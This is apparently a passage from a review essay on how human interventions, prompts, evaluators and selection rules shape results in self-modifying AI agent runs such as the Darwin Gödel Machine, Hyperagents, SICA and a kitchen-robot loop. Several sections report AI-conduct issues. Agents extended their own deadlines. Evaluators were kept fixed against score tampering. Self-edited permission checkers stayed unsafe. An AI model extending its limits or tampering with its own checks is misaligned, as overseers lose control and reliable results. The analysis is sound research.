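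Revising a prompt after a failure is ordinary engineering, but it can obscure where the learning happened. A reader who sees a run of 80 rounds would naturally assume that all the learning happened within them, even if some of it came from a person revising the prompt.

### One failure or several

The choice of evidence can matter as much as the advice. The DGM gives o1 one agent's attempt at one task. Liu and colleagues argue that this wastes most of what the archive contains, because the loop uses the other attempts only to decide which agent to modify next. Their method, MGM, can also give the modifier one agent's attempts at two tasks, or attempts at the same task by agents from two lineages. In the two-lineage case, the modifier looks for useful behaviour in the other agent's attempt and builds something similar, rather than copying that agent's code.

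They explain the advantage with a simple mathematical model. Each agent has many parts, each either right or wrong, and a task succeeds only if every part it needs is right. Suppose a failed task needs four parts, one of which is faulty. If the modifier picks one of the four at random to edit, it has a one in four chance of picking the faulty one. If the same fault caused a second task to fail, and that task shares only two of the four parts, the fault must be in one of those two, and the chance rises to one in two. An attempt by an agent that solved the task can narrow the choice in a similar way.

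The argument depends on the two failures having a common cause. If they don't, looking for what they share could lead the modifier to change a part that works. Liu and colleagues also ran simulations in which MGM beat the older methods, but they chose how much better MGM was at finding faults. The simulations therefore show what would follow if comparing failures helps, and only the coding benchmarks can test whether it does.

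On Polyglot, MGM's final agent scored about 15 points higher than the one from HGM, which showed the modifier single failures instead of comparisons. The comparisons probably explain some of the gap. But MGM also favoured test tasks that earlier agents had failed, so the evidence shown to the modifier wasn't the only difference between the two methods. People also set the probability of using each kind of comparison.

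### One paragraph in a robotics run

In Wang's 123-round kitchen-robot run, the wording of the instructions seemed to affect whether the agents made edits. For each problem the loop selected, an agent could propose a change or decline. At one point, the agents were told in one paragraph of the instructions that the tests would reject repairs that worked only in a particular recorded situation. In rounds 93 and 94, the agents declined every problem. In another paragraph, they were told that a rejected attempt would be the starting point for the next one. In round 96, 11 of 12 attempts were real edits.

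An agent that has read that a common type of repair will fail has a good reason not to submit one, however long it thinks. That would fit another of Wang's observations, that raising the agents' reasoning effort from low to medium before round 85 had no visible effect. The agents got one skill change accepted in the nine rounds before the increase and one in the eight rounds after it.

Wang's round-by-round record makes the effect of the wording look somewhat less dramatic than the summary does. It lists nine attempts in rounds 93 and 94, one of which did reach a test before failing. In round 95, half of the eight attempts were still refusals. The enthusiasm of round 96 did not last, either:

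| Rounds | Attempts | Real edits | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90–92 | 21 | 13 | 62% |
| 93–94 | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| 95 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 96 | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| 97–101 | 37 | 25 | 68% |

The agents went back to editing at about the rate they had before the collapse. The simplest reading is that the warning discouraged editing, the later paragraph reversed that effect, and editing was unusually high in round 96 partly by chance. Wang says only that the paragraphs "coincided" with the changes in behaviour, which is appropriately cautious because there was only one run and many other repairs were going on at the same time.

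Ten of the 11 edits in round 96 failed their tests, so more edits did not mean much more progress. The number of edits also depended largely on the instructions, which makes it an unreliable sign of the agents' initiative. In the DGM, instructions could not affect the number of edits in the same way, because o1 must return one plan every time and the form has no place for a refusal.

### Letting the program rewrite its instructions

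If people's instructions limit a search, one remedy is to let the search change them. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt at this, keeps a population of task prompts, each of which tells a language model how to solve some type of problem. It scores them on training problems, keeps the better ones and has the model rewrite them. The instructions for rewriting, called mutation prompts, play the same role as modification prompts in self-editing agents. *Promptbreeder*'s new step was to have the model rewrite the mutation prompts too. People wrote the initial set of mutation prompts.

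One task prompt that *Promptbreeder* evolved for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, told the model to show its working neatly, use correct notation and write in full sentences. Across a range of benchmarks, the evolved prompts beat two well-known human techniques, asking the model to reason step by step and asking it to plan first. The rest of the program stayed as people had written it, so *Promptbreeder* could change how it asked for a better prompt but could not give itself a new tool or a memory.

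*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole programs. It criticises the fixed diagnosis step in the DGM, which Jenny Zhang also led, as a bottleneck. The DGM could get better at improving itself only because its tasks and its self-modifications both involved programming. An agent that got better at writing poetry, for example, would not get better at editing its own code.

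A hyperagent is a single editable program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program, including its own part. DGM-H, the version built on the DGM, uses neither o1 nor a list of advice. Its first meta agent receives a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code in a given folder, along with the location of earlier results and the number of rounds left.

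People removed most of the instructions but gave the starting agent a better editor. It can already replace a piece of text, insert lines and show part of a file, features much like those the DGM's agents had to add themselves.

DGM-H improved about as much as the DGM on Polyglot. Over five runs of 80 rounds, its median score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain of 18.3 points compared with the DGM's 16.5. A gain of that size therefore did not require a long prompt written for coding. However, the two systems started from different agents, and the DGM still finished four points higher.

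### Fixed, hand-customised and editable procedures

The comparisons outside programming are more useful, because there Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the DGM with both its original coding prompt and a prompt they rewrote by hand to suit the new tasks. The version with the rewritten prompt is DGM-custom. In one domain, agents predicted whether machine-learning conferences had accepted or rejected a paper. In the other, they wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns. Each method ran five times for 100 rounds. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

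| Method | What directs the changes | Paper review | Reward design |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Starting agent | Nothing | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | Fixed prompt written for coding | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM-custom | Fixed prompt rewritten by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| DGM-H with a frozen meta agent | The first meta agent throughout | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
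| DGM-H | A meta agent that can rewrite itself | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |

The two DGM rows show how much a human-written prompt can matter. The rewrite was fairly light. It replaced the places for a GitHub issue, a code patch and private tests with places for a task description and a report of results, added the task agent's code, and changed "coding agent" to "coding/task agent" in several sentences. Much of the rest stayed word for word the same. These changes were enough for a method that had failed in both domains to match the standard reward function for the robot.

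The paper-review scores exaggerate the difference, though. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that the starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format. Random guesses in that format would score about 0.5. So most of the increase from 0.0 to 0.590 could come from learning the format, and only about 0.09 from judging papers better than chance. DGM-H's score of 0.710 is about 0.21 above chance.

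DGM-H had a higher median than DGM-custom in both domains, but neither difference was statistically significant. The lack of significance is only weak evidence that the two are equally good. With five runs per method, the exact form of the test cannot give a p-value below about 0.03 even when every pair of runs favours the same method, so it would miss all but the most consistent differences. In the robot test, which was to raise the robot's body as high as possible, DGM-H's agents nearly always wrote rewards that made it jump, while DGM-custom's agents often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall. These results tentatively suggest that the editable procedure did at least roughly as well as a prompt that people had adapted by hand, without requiring that work.

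The one-line instruction was not enough by itself. When the first meta agent made all the changes and could not improve, the median paper-review score stayed at zero. The frozen version of the DGM, guided by o1 and a detailed prompt, did much better on SWE-bench. The tasks and starting agents were too different for a direct comparison, but the results are consistent with the idea that a modifier needs a good procedure, which the loop has to develop if people do not write one.

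DGM-H developed procedures that included records of past scores and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one stored note, the agent recorded that a recent change had made the reviewer accept 94% of papers, while accuracy fell to 52%. It called the change an over-correction, and in a later note it set out explicit grounds for rejection. People wrote warnings like these into the DGM's prompt, whereas in DGM-H the agent wrote them for its successors.

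### Carrying a procedure to a new task

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether notes of this kind are useful beyond the task that produced them. They took agents that had evolved on paper review and reward design, froze each meta agent, and let it modify task agents for 50 rounds on a third task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

The median gain on the new task was 0.630 with both parts of an evolved hyperagent, 0.620 with only the evolved meta agent, 0.100 with only the evolved task agent, and zero with neither. Most of the gain therefore came from the meta agent's procedure for making changes, which had developed during the earlier runs. Agents from DGM-custom gained nothing on the new task. Their earlier success had depended on a prompt that people kept outside the agent, so they had no such procedure of their own to transfer.

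This is the best evidence in the paper that a loop can learn to direct its own changes. Its main weakness is the weak baseline. The meta agent used for comparison is deliberately simple, and the task agents again started with scores of zero because they did not format their answers correctly, so some of the gain must come from fixing the formatting.

The advantage also shrank when a new hyperagent had more time, so the earlier experience seems to have mainly provided a head start. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, those that started from evolved hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

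Neither group's median matched ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader that scored 0.670. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used that grader as the starting task agent and added an evolved meta agent, the resulting grader scored 0.700. On the full set of grading problems, accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.601. This gain of 0.040 is much smaller than the gain of 0.630 from a starting task agent that could not format its answers, but it shows that the method can improve a grader that people had already designed carefully.

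### What people still write in *Hyperagents*

In their main experiments, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not let a hyperagent edit the evaluator, the tasks, the underlying model, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. Each round also has a time limit. They argue that every real system has some fixed boundary, and that keeping these parts fixed stops agents from tampering with their own scores and makes runs comparable. In a separate, preliminary experiment, they let agents change the rule for choosing parents. People also wrote the first instruction and the first tools.

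Some of these fixed parts can act as instructions without containing advice. When DGM-H worked on paper review and reward design in the same run, each new agent first took a short test in both. If it got none of its first ten paper reviews right, the program skipped the remaining tasks in both domains and scored them as zero. Nobody told the meta agent to fix the format of the answers first, but until it did, few other changes could raise the score much.

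## Repairs and other interventions while a run is under way

Few teams record in detail what people change during a run. The fullest record, published in September 2026, is from Wang's kitchen-robot run. It lists the repairs and the round that exposed each fault.

### Who could change what in the kitchen run

An orchestrator agent wrote a program for each task as a chain of calls to skills, such as finding an object, moving within reach of it and grasping it. A proposer agent, the modifier, read the records of failed steps and wrote or rewrote skills. A research agent found and installed external models that the skills could call, for example to plan a grasp.

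People could repair only the harness, which here included a description of what the robot's motors could do.

The fridge task needed about 15 steps, and none of its 486 completed attempts succeeded. A cabinet task failed in all 256 attempts. The robot got an item into the sink in 14 of 230 attempts, but an earlier step had failed in nine of those. In most of the 14, the gripper opened in the wrong place and the object happened to fall in.

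The proposer made 847 attempts, including refusals and requests for research, and 57 skill changes passed every test. Humans made 113 repairs, about twice as many.

### What the 113 repairs altered

Wang groups the repairs by what they fixed and concludes that most corrected what the agents were told, what they remembered or what they were rewarded for. The round-by-round record has 118 short descriptions, slightly more than the number of repairs. The table sorts these descriptions roughly, and several could go in a different row.

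| What the repair altered | Entries | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| Evidence about failures and about the robot | About 30 | Reporting that a target is out of view; correcting the stated speed of the base |
| Acceptance tests | About 25 | Requiring a difference between two skills to appear again on a rerun |
| Memory and the choice of the next problem | 20–25 | Dropping conclusions that rested on an old evaluator; moving on from stalled problems |
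| Simulator, replay and running processes | About 30 | Restarting crashed model processes; allowing more time for long programs |
| External models, tasks and task programs | Under 10 | Letting agents add new kinds of model |

About two thirds of the entries are in the first three rows, which agrees with Wang's conclusion. These repairs affected what the agents could learn from a failure. Most of the repairs in the fourth row kept the equipment working, and almost any long software project needs repairs like that.

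The entries are spread over 60 of the 123 rounds, and the last fault on the list surfaced in round 112. The final 11 rounds are therefore the closest thing in the run to a test of the repaired harness. In those rounds the agents got one skill change accepted, and all 132 attempts at the three tasks failed. Eleven rounds are too few to show that the repaired loop could never have worked, but removing the known faults did not produce quick success.

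### A search skill that began with a better diagnosis

In rounds 2 and 3, the evaluator described one common failure as "no task object near point", meaning that the robot had pointed to a place where the object wasn't. The description was the same whether the robot had misjudged what it saw or its cameras had never faced the object.

After round 2, people changed the evaluator to account for visibility, and by round 4 the diagnosis was "target not in view". In response, the agent requested a model to help it look around, but the request did not produce a working one. People then let agents add new kinds of external model, and in round 5 the research agent registered one for moving the base to a better viewpoint. The agent repaired the model and built a search skill around it. Deployed skills later called the model 520 times.

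This is the run's best example of an agent finding a new capability. Nobody told the agent to search, and it made the model usable itself. But it made the request only after a person had changed the evaluator to separate "wrong place" from "can't see it", and the request succeeded only after a second repair. One run cannot show whether the agent would eventually have worked out the problem from the old diagnosis.

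Wang reports that failures in which the target was outside every view disappeared from deployment. The round-by-round record suggests less complete success, since "target not in view" recurs among the problems in later rounds, and one attempt at the sink task failed for that reason in the last round.

### A wrong definition of "reachable"

Before the robot can grasp an object, its base has to stop close enough for the arm to reach it. For much of the run, the evaluator counted a target as reachable if it was within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm. The agents wrote an approach skill that stopped at this limit. In 276 recorded successes, the distance was between 0.849 and 0.850 metres. The evaluator passed these positions, but the arm could not reach the object from them.

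Other descriptions of the robot were wrong. The stated base speed was 0.0016 metres per step, but the measured speed was 0.037, about 23 times as fast. The description also left out the torso lift, which the robot needed to reach the top shelf. The proposer reported missing information of this kind 34 times.

People corrected these faults in stages. After round 37 they tied the reachability check to the robot's actual controller and added the torso to the description. They corrected the speed and lift models after rounds 56 and 57, and after round 73 they separated different causes of failed reaches. From round 74, the agents received a new diagnosis, "tool path blocked", meaning that something was in the arm's way. The agents were still receiving it in the last round, so the more accurate diagnosis had not led to a solution.

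The agents wrote every line of the approach skill, but the stopping distance came from a number that people had put in the evaluator and that the agents could not change. That number was wrong. With the right one, the same optimisation might have been useful.

### Research requests recorded as failures

The proposer could ask for research into a missing capability by leaving a written request in either of two places. For much of the run, the harness tested requests left in one of those places as if they were robot code, and recorded them as failed attempts because they did not move the robot. This happened to 88 proposals, 46 of which concerned finding the right part of the fridge.

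The mistake then affected later rounds through the agents' memory, because they treated an untested idea as one that had failed. Fifteen times, a proposer read the history, concluded that somebody had already asked for the model it wanted, and declined to work on the problem. In one case it explained, "I do not duplicate that request".

After rounds 103, 110 and 111, people corrected how requests were handled. Their remedy was to record the status of each idea: tested and rejected, impossible to test, stopped by an equipment fault, pending, or never run. Only "tested and rejected" now counts against an idea.

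The research agent then registered many more models, but the robot's skills never called any of the 11 it first registered between rounds 114 and 121. This was because of another gap in the harness. The registration test checked that a model could answer a sample query, but no part of the loop was responsible for getting a skill to use it. Time was also short for the two newest models, which had only 24 attempts left in which a skill could have called them.

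### Help outside the numbered repairs

The list of 113 leaves out the changes of model or reasoning effort and the added tasks. However, one entry after round 65, "three support tasks", seems to refer to the added tasks, so it is not completely clear what the list covers. The cabinet task began in round 60 and the sink task in round 66. All 14 successes came on the sink task, so without it the run would have ended with no completed tasks.

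The most revealing addition was an idea. The robot's perception models could find shelves but could not tell which one was "the top shelf". The agents tried to compensate with geometric rules, until the skill for finding regions had 3,056 lines and 33 numerical thresholds. One recurring problem had two recorded scenes, and over 27 attempts the agents fixed one scene every time but never fixed the other.

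A person then suggested using a vision-language model, which can answer questions about an image. In a small check outside the loop, Qwen2.5-VL, an open model of this type, correctly located both the top shelf and the one below it in all four recorded views, taking about a second per query. The agents built several tools of this kind, but no skill ever called them, so the suggestion did not change the robot's results.

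Had it worked, the agents would have written the successful code themselves, and a person would still have supplied the idea that mattered most.

### Was the agent the bottleneck?

Wang says it rarely was. The agents often diagnosed harness faults correctly, sometimes while explaining why they were declining a problem. Even a capable agent cannot learn the right lesson when the verdict it receives is incorrect. Wang also blames the perception models and the length of the tasks.

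A simple formula explains the difficulty with long tasks. Suppose a change makes one step in a chain more reliable and leaves the other steps alone. Then:

gain in task success = chance of reaching the step × gain at that step × chance of completing every later step

As an illustration, suppose the robot reaches a step in 10% of attempts and has a 10% chance of finishing the task after passing it. Raising the success rate at that step by 20 percentage points would raise overall success by only 0.2 points, or one extra success in 500 attempts. The whole run contained only 486 completed fridge attempts. Later steps also produce fewer failures for the agents to study, because the robot seldom gets that far. Once all three tasks were in use, 57% of fridge attempts failed at the first step and only 0.9% passed five steps.

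A repair could therefore be correct without changing the success rate. A grasping change accepted in round 118 did better in repeated tests on a new scene and a held-out one, yet the next 60 attempts at the tasks all failed.

Faulty acceptance tests also make the agents' progress hard to judge. One test required a change to fix at least 60% of a problem's recorded cases, but most problems had only one or two, so a change that fixed one of two failed. In rounds 40 to 65, the tests also accepted 22 changes that had neither won nor lost any comparison with the existing skill. When people reran 36 comparisons in which the old and new skills had produced different results, 16 of the differences did not recur.

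The agents made 57 accepted changes, 55 in the first 102 rounds and only two in the last 21, after people had repaired the tests and the memory. Stricter tests may have stopped weak changes, or the remaining problems may have been harder. In either case, accepted changes from different parts of the run aren't directly comparable, so "two repairs per accepted change" only roughly measures how much help the agents needed.

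Wang's view is plausible, but the top-shelf problem is a partial exception. The agents could request new models, yet they kept asking for improvements to the existing perception model. Wang attributes this to their assignment, which was to repair the failing part. The loss of so many requests probably contributed too. Still, a better agent might have questioned the choice of model sooner.

Wang studied one run in one simulated kitchen, with no comparison run in which people withheld a repair, so the study cannot settle the matter. Wang therefore claims only to have identified mechanisms, not to have measured how large their effects are.

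*ENPIRE*, a framework for coding agents that improve real robots, offers some support. It has dedicated modules for resetting the scene and checking the result, and Wang reports that its agents reached near-perfect success on tasks requiring dexterity. The tasks were different, so the comparison shows only that agents can do well at robotics inside a harness designed for it.

### Sorting interventions by what they alter

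Interventions in other runs range from restarting a program to redirecting the whole project. A simple count gives these equal weight, so sorting them by what they change is more useful.

| What the intervention alters | Example from the kitchen run | What it can determine |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Restarting a crashed model process | Whether the run continues |
| Evidence | Reporting that a target is out of view | Which faults the agent can recognise |
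| Acceptance rule | Requiring a result to appear again | Which changes survive |
| Memory | Marking a lost request as never run | Which ideas the agent drops or tries again |
| Model | Changing the model or its reasoning effort | How good the agent's proposals can be |
| The idea itself | Suggesting a vision-language model | Which solution the agent tries |

New tasks are mainly a form of evidence, since they give the agent different failures to learn from, but they can also change what counts as success. Jiang and colleagues report that in CARE, the food-delivery system, operators may revise the business rules while a version of the agent is serving customers, so an answer that was correct under the old rules could become wrong.

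The statement "the agent wrote every change" can be true for every row of the table, and would be false only if a person edited the code that the agent is supposed to edit. Evidence, acceptance rules, memory, the model and ideas can all determine what the agent achieves, even if it wrote every change. Infrastructure repairs usually matter less, because restarting a program gives the agent no information about its task. One exception was the repair to the robot's torso control, which also affected which shelves the robot could reach.

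*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five runs in which agents chose a research question and wrote a paper with little outside help except with infrastructure. A person set up an access key and opened a terminal. A management agent then sent 12 messages to resume work after usage limits, two to resume it after other stops, and five that passed on reviews. None of these messages contained research advice from a person. In three runs, an agent mistook an old resumption message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds.

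Help with ideas can be much rarer and matter more. In *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026), an agent ran machine-learning experiments for over 30 days and received a human directive about every three to five days. Most were major changes of direction, such as switching to another family of models. In the best project, the agent tried over 200 configurations and improved the target measure by 52%. It chose the settings itself, but six to ten well-timed changes of direction could account for a good deal of such a gain. The frequency of the directives doesn't show how much they contributed.

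*Deep Researcher Agent* and *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) both concern experiments on other models, not an agent's changes to itself. The second paper lists every intervention by type. During one phase, people noticed that progress had stalled and amended the agent's brief to favour structural innovation over adjusting settings. They also required the agent to read its full research log at the start of each session. The paper calls all the interventions strategic and credits the agent with every tactical decision. That division of labour is reasonable, but the stalled agent had not changed strategy on its own.

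*MatHarness* (2026), on an agent for materials science, instead divides human interventions into one-time improvements, such as a safety rule that becomes a reusable skill, and the oversight that every new run needs. It measures continuous autonomy only by the second, because the effort per run of a one-time improvement shrinks as more runs use it. This makes sense for estimating how much staff time the next run will take, but it is less suitable for explaining a past result, because a correction that somebody made once and the agent used a thousand times could have contributed more than all the later supervision.

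### Who wrote the change and who noticed the problem

Counts of an agent's code changes can hide human involvement in the same way. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes Hope, an agent that has modified its own code while talking to the public. Over 161 days, Hope's code received 1,085 self-modification commits. The agent wrote 94.2% of them, which leaves about 63 that it did not write.

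People could not order Hope to make a change. They could complain or suggest something, and the agent decided whether to act. When users noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, the agent found the cause and added a guard against duplicates. The agent itself detected that its reviews of its own code were failing, traced the fault to an overlong input, and rebuilt the way it assembled that input. Both fixes presumably fall within the 94.2% counted as the agent's work, though people supplied the evidence for only the first. About 3,600 people took part, so they were a large source of evidence.

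The operator also controlled Hope's model routing and budget and could stop it at any time. Changing the model could affect the quality of every later commit without adding to the number of human-written commits. Razzhigaev and colleagues benchmarked frozen versions on a separate line of development, so their scores do not measure what Hope gained from its 161 days.

The documentation of yologdev's *yoyo*, an open-source coding agent, states that "No human writes its code." The agent started from an example of about 200 lines and had over 31,000 after 24 days. The script that runs it collects issues from its GitHub page, including requests for help that a person may have answered. People can therefore influence what the agent works on even if they write none of its code.

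### Changing the rule and keeping the proposals

An experiment can isolate the effect of an intervention, which uncontrolled runs like these cannot do. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit programs that check whether a user has permission to do something. They then applied two acceptance rules to the same failed program, with the same two proposed replacements and the same test results.

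In 14 cases all three programs failed. One rule kept the current program when nothing passed, so the unsafe version stayed in use every time. The other rule returned to the original program, which was correct, and this restored safety every time. These results follow almost directly from the two rules, but they show that people can affect a run's outcome without changing any proposal.

In a second experiment, the team changed the permission rules partway through 48 runs, which made some formerly correct programs unsafe. With the old scores still in place, 22 runs continued to select unsafe programs, although each of their archives contained a correct one. When the team refreshed the scores and let the search continue for the same number of edits, all 48 runs ended with programs that passed the updated tests. Separate tests showed that three of those programs were still unsafe, which the updated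 tests did not detect.

### AskALCF: experts as part of the design

In the kitchen run, people stepped in whenever they found a fault. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that includes expert intervention by design. The system supports users of the supercomputers at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility in Illinois. Its question-answering service retrieves documents and gives them to a language model. A second part examines the answers and decides whether a problem came from a missing document, a failed search, the prompt, the model or a broken tool.

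Ordered rules produce the first diagnosis, and an agent checks it. Experts then correct the diagnosis where necessary and explain why. They also propose improvements to the rules, to the checking agent's instructions, and to the conditions that determine when that agent may overrule the rules. For each proposal, they state in advance which cases should change and which should stay the same.

The team tested 12 such proposals and accepted three. The diagnoses agreed with the experts on 108 of 150 cases before the changes and on 123 afterwards. On the 52 cases the team had kept out of the design process, agreement rose from 35 to 40. About two thirds of the 150 cases had a label from only one expert, so the reference answers may contain errors.

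The evidence is stronger for the first of the three changes than for the other two. The first change, which gave the checking agent more authority in specified situations, corrected nine diagnoses and made no correct ones wrong. It reused stored answers, so random variation could not have produced the gain. The other two changes each raised the number of correct diagnoses by three. However, an edit that should have had no effect still changed between nine and 11 of 171 diagnoses. The cases named in advance offer some protection against mistaking that noise for progress, but a gain of three is small compared with the noise.

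Nine of the 12 proposals from people who knew the system well failed their tests. In the kitchen run, people added 113 repairs without testing each one in a controlled comparison. Most of those repairs corrected obvious faults, but given how often the tested proposals failed, some may have done nothing and a few may have made the loop worse. Wang suggests that future loops should test changes to the harness too.

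People also decide what reaches AskALCF's users. Support staff must approve each reply to a support ticket, and documentation owners must approve changes to the documentation. None of the system's proposed documentation changes had yet been approved and reached the live service, so the measured improvements come from offline tests.

One experiment shows why the approval matters. The assistant often asked users for more detail when it already had enough information, so the team tried a revised prompt on 288 questions. The number of clarifying questions fell from 128 to 101 with one model and from 68 to 37 with another. But the number of cases where the assistant should have asked and didn't rose from four to nine with the first model and from 17 to 24 with the second. The team leaves it to the experts to decide whether this trade-off is worthwhile.

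## Discarding variants, restarting runs and choosing which run to report

A self-modifying run produces many variants and ends with one. People can affect the reported result at three points by discarding variants or choosing between runs. Before the run, they write the rules the program uses to discard or skip variants. During the run, they can delete a variant, abandon a lineage or start again. Afterwards, they choose which run to publish. The code contains the automatic rules, so anyone who reruns it applies them too. It doesn't record which variants people removed by hand, and readers of the paper don't see the unpublished runs.

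### The Darwin Gödel Machine's rules

The DGM keeps only the variants that can still edit code, about half of them, and tests each on 10, 60 or 200 tasks. To be tested on all 200 SWE-bench tasks, a variant must solve over 40% of the first 60 and rank in the archive's top two. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% threshold after seeing how much scores varied in preliminary runs. The rule is sensible because a variant that was lucky on 60 tasks is unlikely to be as lucky on 140 more.

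People also chose the tasks, and took them from few projects. The first ten all come from Django, a framework for building websites. The next 50 come half from Django and half from Sphinx, a tool for writing documentation. Django accounts for 153 of the full 200, although SWE-bench Verified covers 12 projects. A variant that happened to suit Django's code would have had an advantage, but the final agent's good result on Polyglot suggests that its ability was not limited to Django.

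On Polyglot, a variant moves from ten tasks to 50 if it solves at least five of the ten (the threshold is more than 40%). If those ten were typical of the benchmark, a variant able to solve 30% of all tasks would advance only about 15% of the time. A variant that didn't advance could still enter the archive, but its score would be based on ten tasks.

An agent can also fade from a run without anyone deleting it, if the program never picks it as a parent. The DGM gives each agent in the archive a weight:

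weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Only children that can still edit code count as working, and an agent with a perfect score is no longer eligible. Zhang and colleagues set the two constants, 10 and 0.5. The 10 controls how strongly selection favors high scores, and 0.5 is the score at which this weighting changes fastest.

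In a hypothetical archive of four agents, the seed has two working children, A and B, and A has one, C. B's score is 30%, so the first part of its weight is 1 / (1 + e²), or 0.119. B has no children, so the second part is 1.

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Seed | 20% | 2 | 0.016 | 2.1% |
| A | 40% | 1 | 0.134 | 17.5% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 15.5% |
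| C | 50% | 0 | 0.500 | 65.0% |

For scores between 20% and 50%, ten extra points roughly double an agent's weight in the selection of parents, and a first working child halves it. An agent with no working children is therefore about as likely to be chosen as one that scores ten points higher and has one working child. Zhang and colleagues set these rules and did not let the loop change them, because their computing budget was limited. They expect that letting the rules evolve too could take exponentially more computing for the same improvements.

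### What changed when the rules changed

Zhang and colleagues also ran the DGM with two simpler ways of choosing a parent. The Polyglot scores are for the 50 tasks used in the search.

| Parent in each round | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weighted choice from the whole archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest agent that can edit code | 23.0% | 14.0% |
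| Seed agent, for comparison | 20.0% | 14.0% |

Without an archive, a bad change becomes the starting point for the next one. The run without an archive barely improved on the seed agent, and only 32.5% of its variants on SWE-bench could still edit code.

Building on the best agent worked better but still ended about ten points lower on SWE-bench. The loss was nearly the same when the unimproved seed made every edit, which gave 39.0%. So in these runs, a rule that people wrote and the agents could not change mattered about as much as the agents' growing skill at editing themselves.

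The archive probably helps because progress is uneven. Two variants in the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. Neither would have had children under the best-so-far rule.

The size of these effects is uncertain, since each alternative seems to have had a single run per benchmark. Spending also differed: the full DGM cost about $22,000 on SWE-bench, while the run without an archive and the run with a fixed modifier cost about $10,000 each. Part of that difference is probably because weak variants get fewer of the staged tests.

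SICA uses the best-so-far rule, but its designers defined "best" more broadly than a test score. Half of a version's rating comes from its score, a quarter from low cost and a quarter from speed:

rating = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost / $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time / 300 seconds)

An attempt that runs out of time gets half the rating it would otherwise get. The weights in the rating can change which version becomes the next parent. Version 14 scored nine points higher than version 12 on SWE-bench, but its overall rating is about 0.66 and version 12's is about 0.67, by a rough calculation from SICA's published averages that leaves out the time-out penalty.

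SICA's archive also keeps failures, which should help the modifier avoid repeating mistakes but also leaves old ideas visible to it. Robeyns and colleagues found that early ideas tended to shape later ones, so a poor idea could keep influencing a run long after the loop has stopped building on the version that contained it.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

Choosing parents by score assumes that good agents produce good descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) compared each agent's score with the best score that any of its descendants later reached, and found a positive but weak correlation. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, it was 0.44 for SICA and 0.29 for the DGM, where 1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 would be none. On Polyglot, it was 0.27 for SICA and 0.38 for the DGM.

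Their own method, HGM, pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent solved four of ten tasks and its two children solved six and eight of ten. The family's rate is 18 out of 30, or 60%. Another agent solved six of ten, but its two children solved three each, so its family's rate is 40%. HGM ranks the first agent higher as a parent, even though the second agent's own score is better.

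HGM then picks parents by a random draw that favours families with high rates but still gives families with few results a fair chance. It decides separately whether to create a new agent or test an old one, and it tests on one task at a time, so a variant that keeps failing uses up less of the budget. The number of agents can grow only as fast as the number of tests raised to the power 0.6, which allows about 55 agents after 800 tests.

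The pooled rate predicted later success better, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant from HGM's prediction, so that no score was used to predict itself. But an agent with many descendants has more chances to produce one high score, which could explain part of any of these correlations.

All three methods then started from the same seed, which solved 40.0% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and could use up to 800 tests. SICA reached 50.0%, the DGM 53.3% and HGM 56.7%. HGM's lead over the DGM is two tasks, too few to settle which is better. Its saving in computing is clearer, since it used 517 processor-hours and the DGM used 1,231.

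A longer HGM run, with 8,000 tests on all of SWE-bench Verified, gives better evidence that the final agent had improved. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4% on Verified, and from 34.8% to 40.1% on tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that were not in Verified.

### When a run gets stuck

SICA's 50.0% in that comparison comes from a run that broke down. After 360 of the 800 budgeted tests (45%), it kept hitting the same error because the text sent to the model was longer than the model could accept. Wang and colleagues record its running time as an infinite loop.

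The best-so-far rule probably made this hard to escape. If the best version cannot complete a modification, no better version appears, so the program selects the same one again. The DGM would eventually have selected a different parent.

Wang and colleagues reported the failure and did not intervene. Their result shows how the method behaves as written, but it may understate what SICA could do with a small fix. A team developing SICA would be tempted to intervene, and any intervention would change what the result means.

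If a team abandons a run after 360 tests and starts again from the seed, a second run of 800 tests brings the total to 1,160. A paper that reports only the second run leaves out almost a third of the work. Restarting can also make the method look more reliable than it is. If 30% of runs get stuck and the team restarts each one until it finishes, every published run will be a success, and readers can't tell how often the method fails.

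Going back to an earlier variant is a larger intervention. Somebody has to decide which variant was still sound, after seeing what became of its descendants. The final lineage will then omit the abandoned changes and look like an unbroken series of improvements, even though the most important step was a person's decision to go back.

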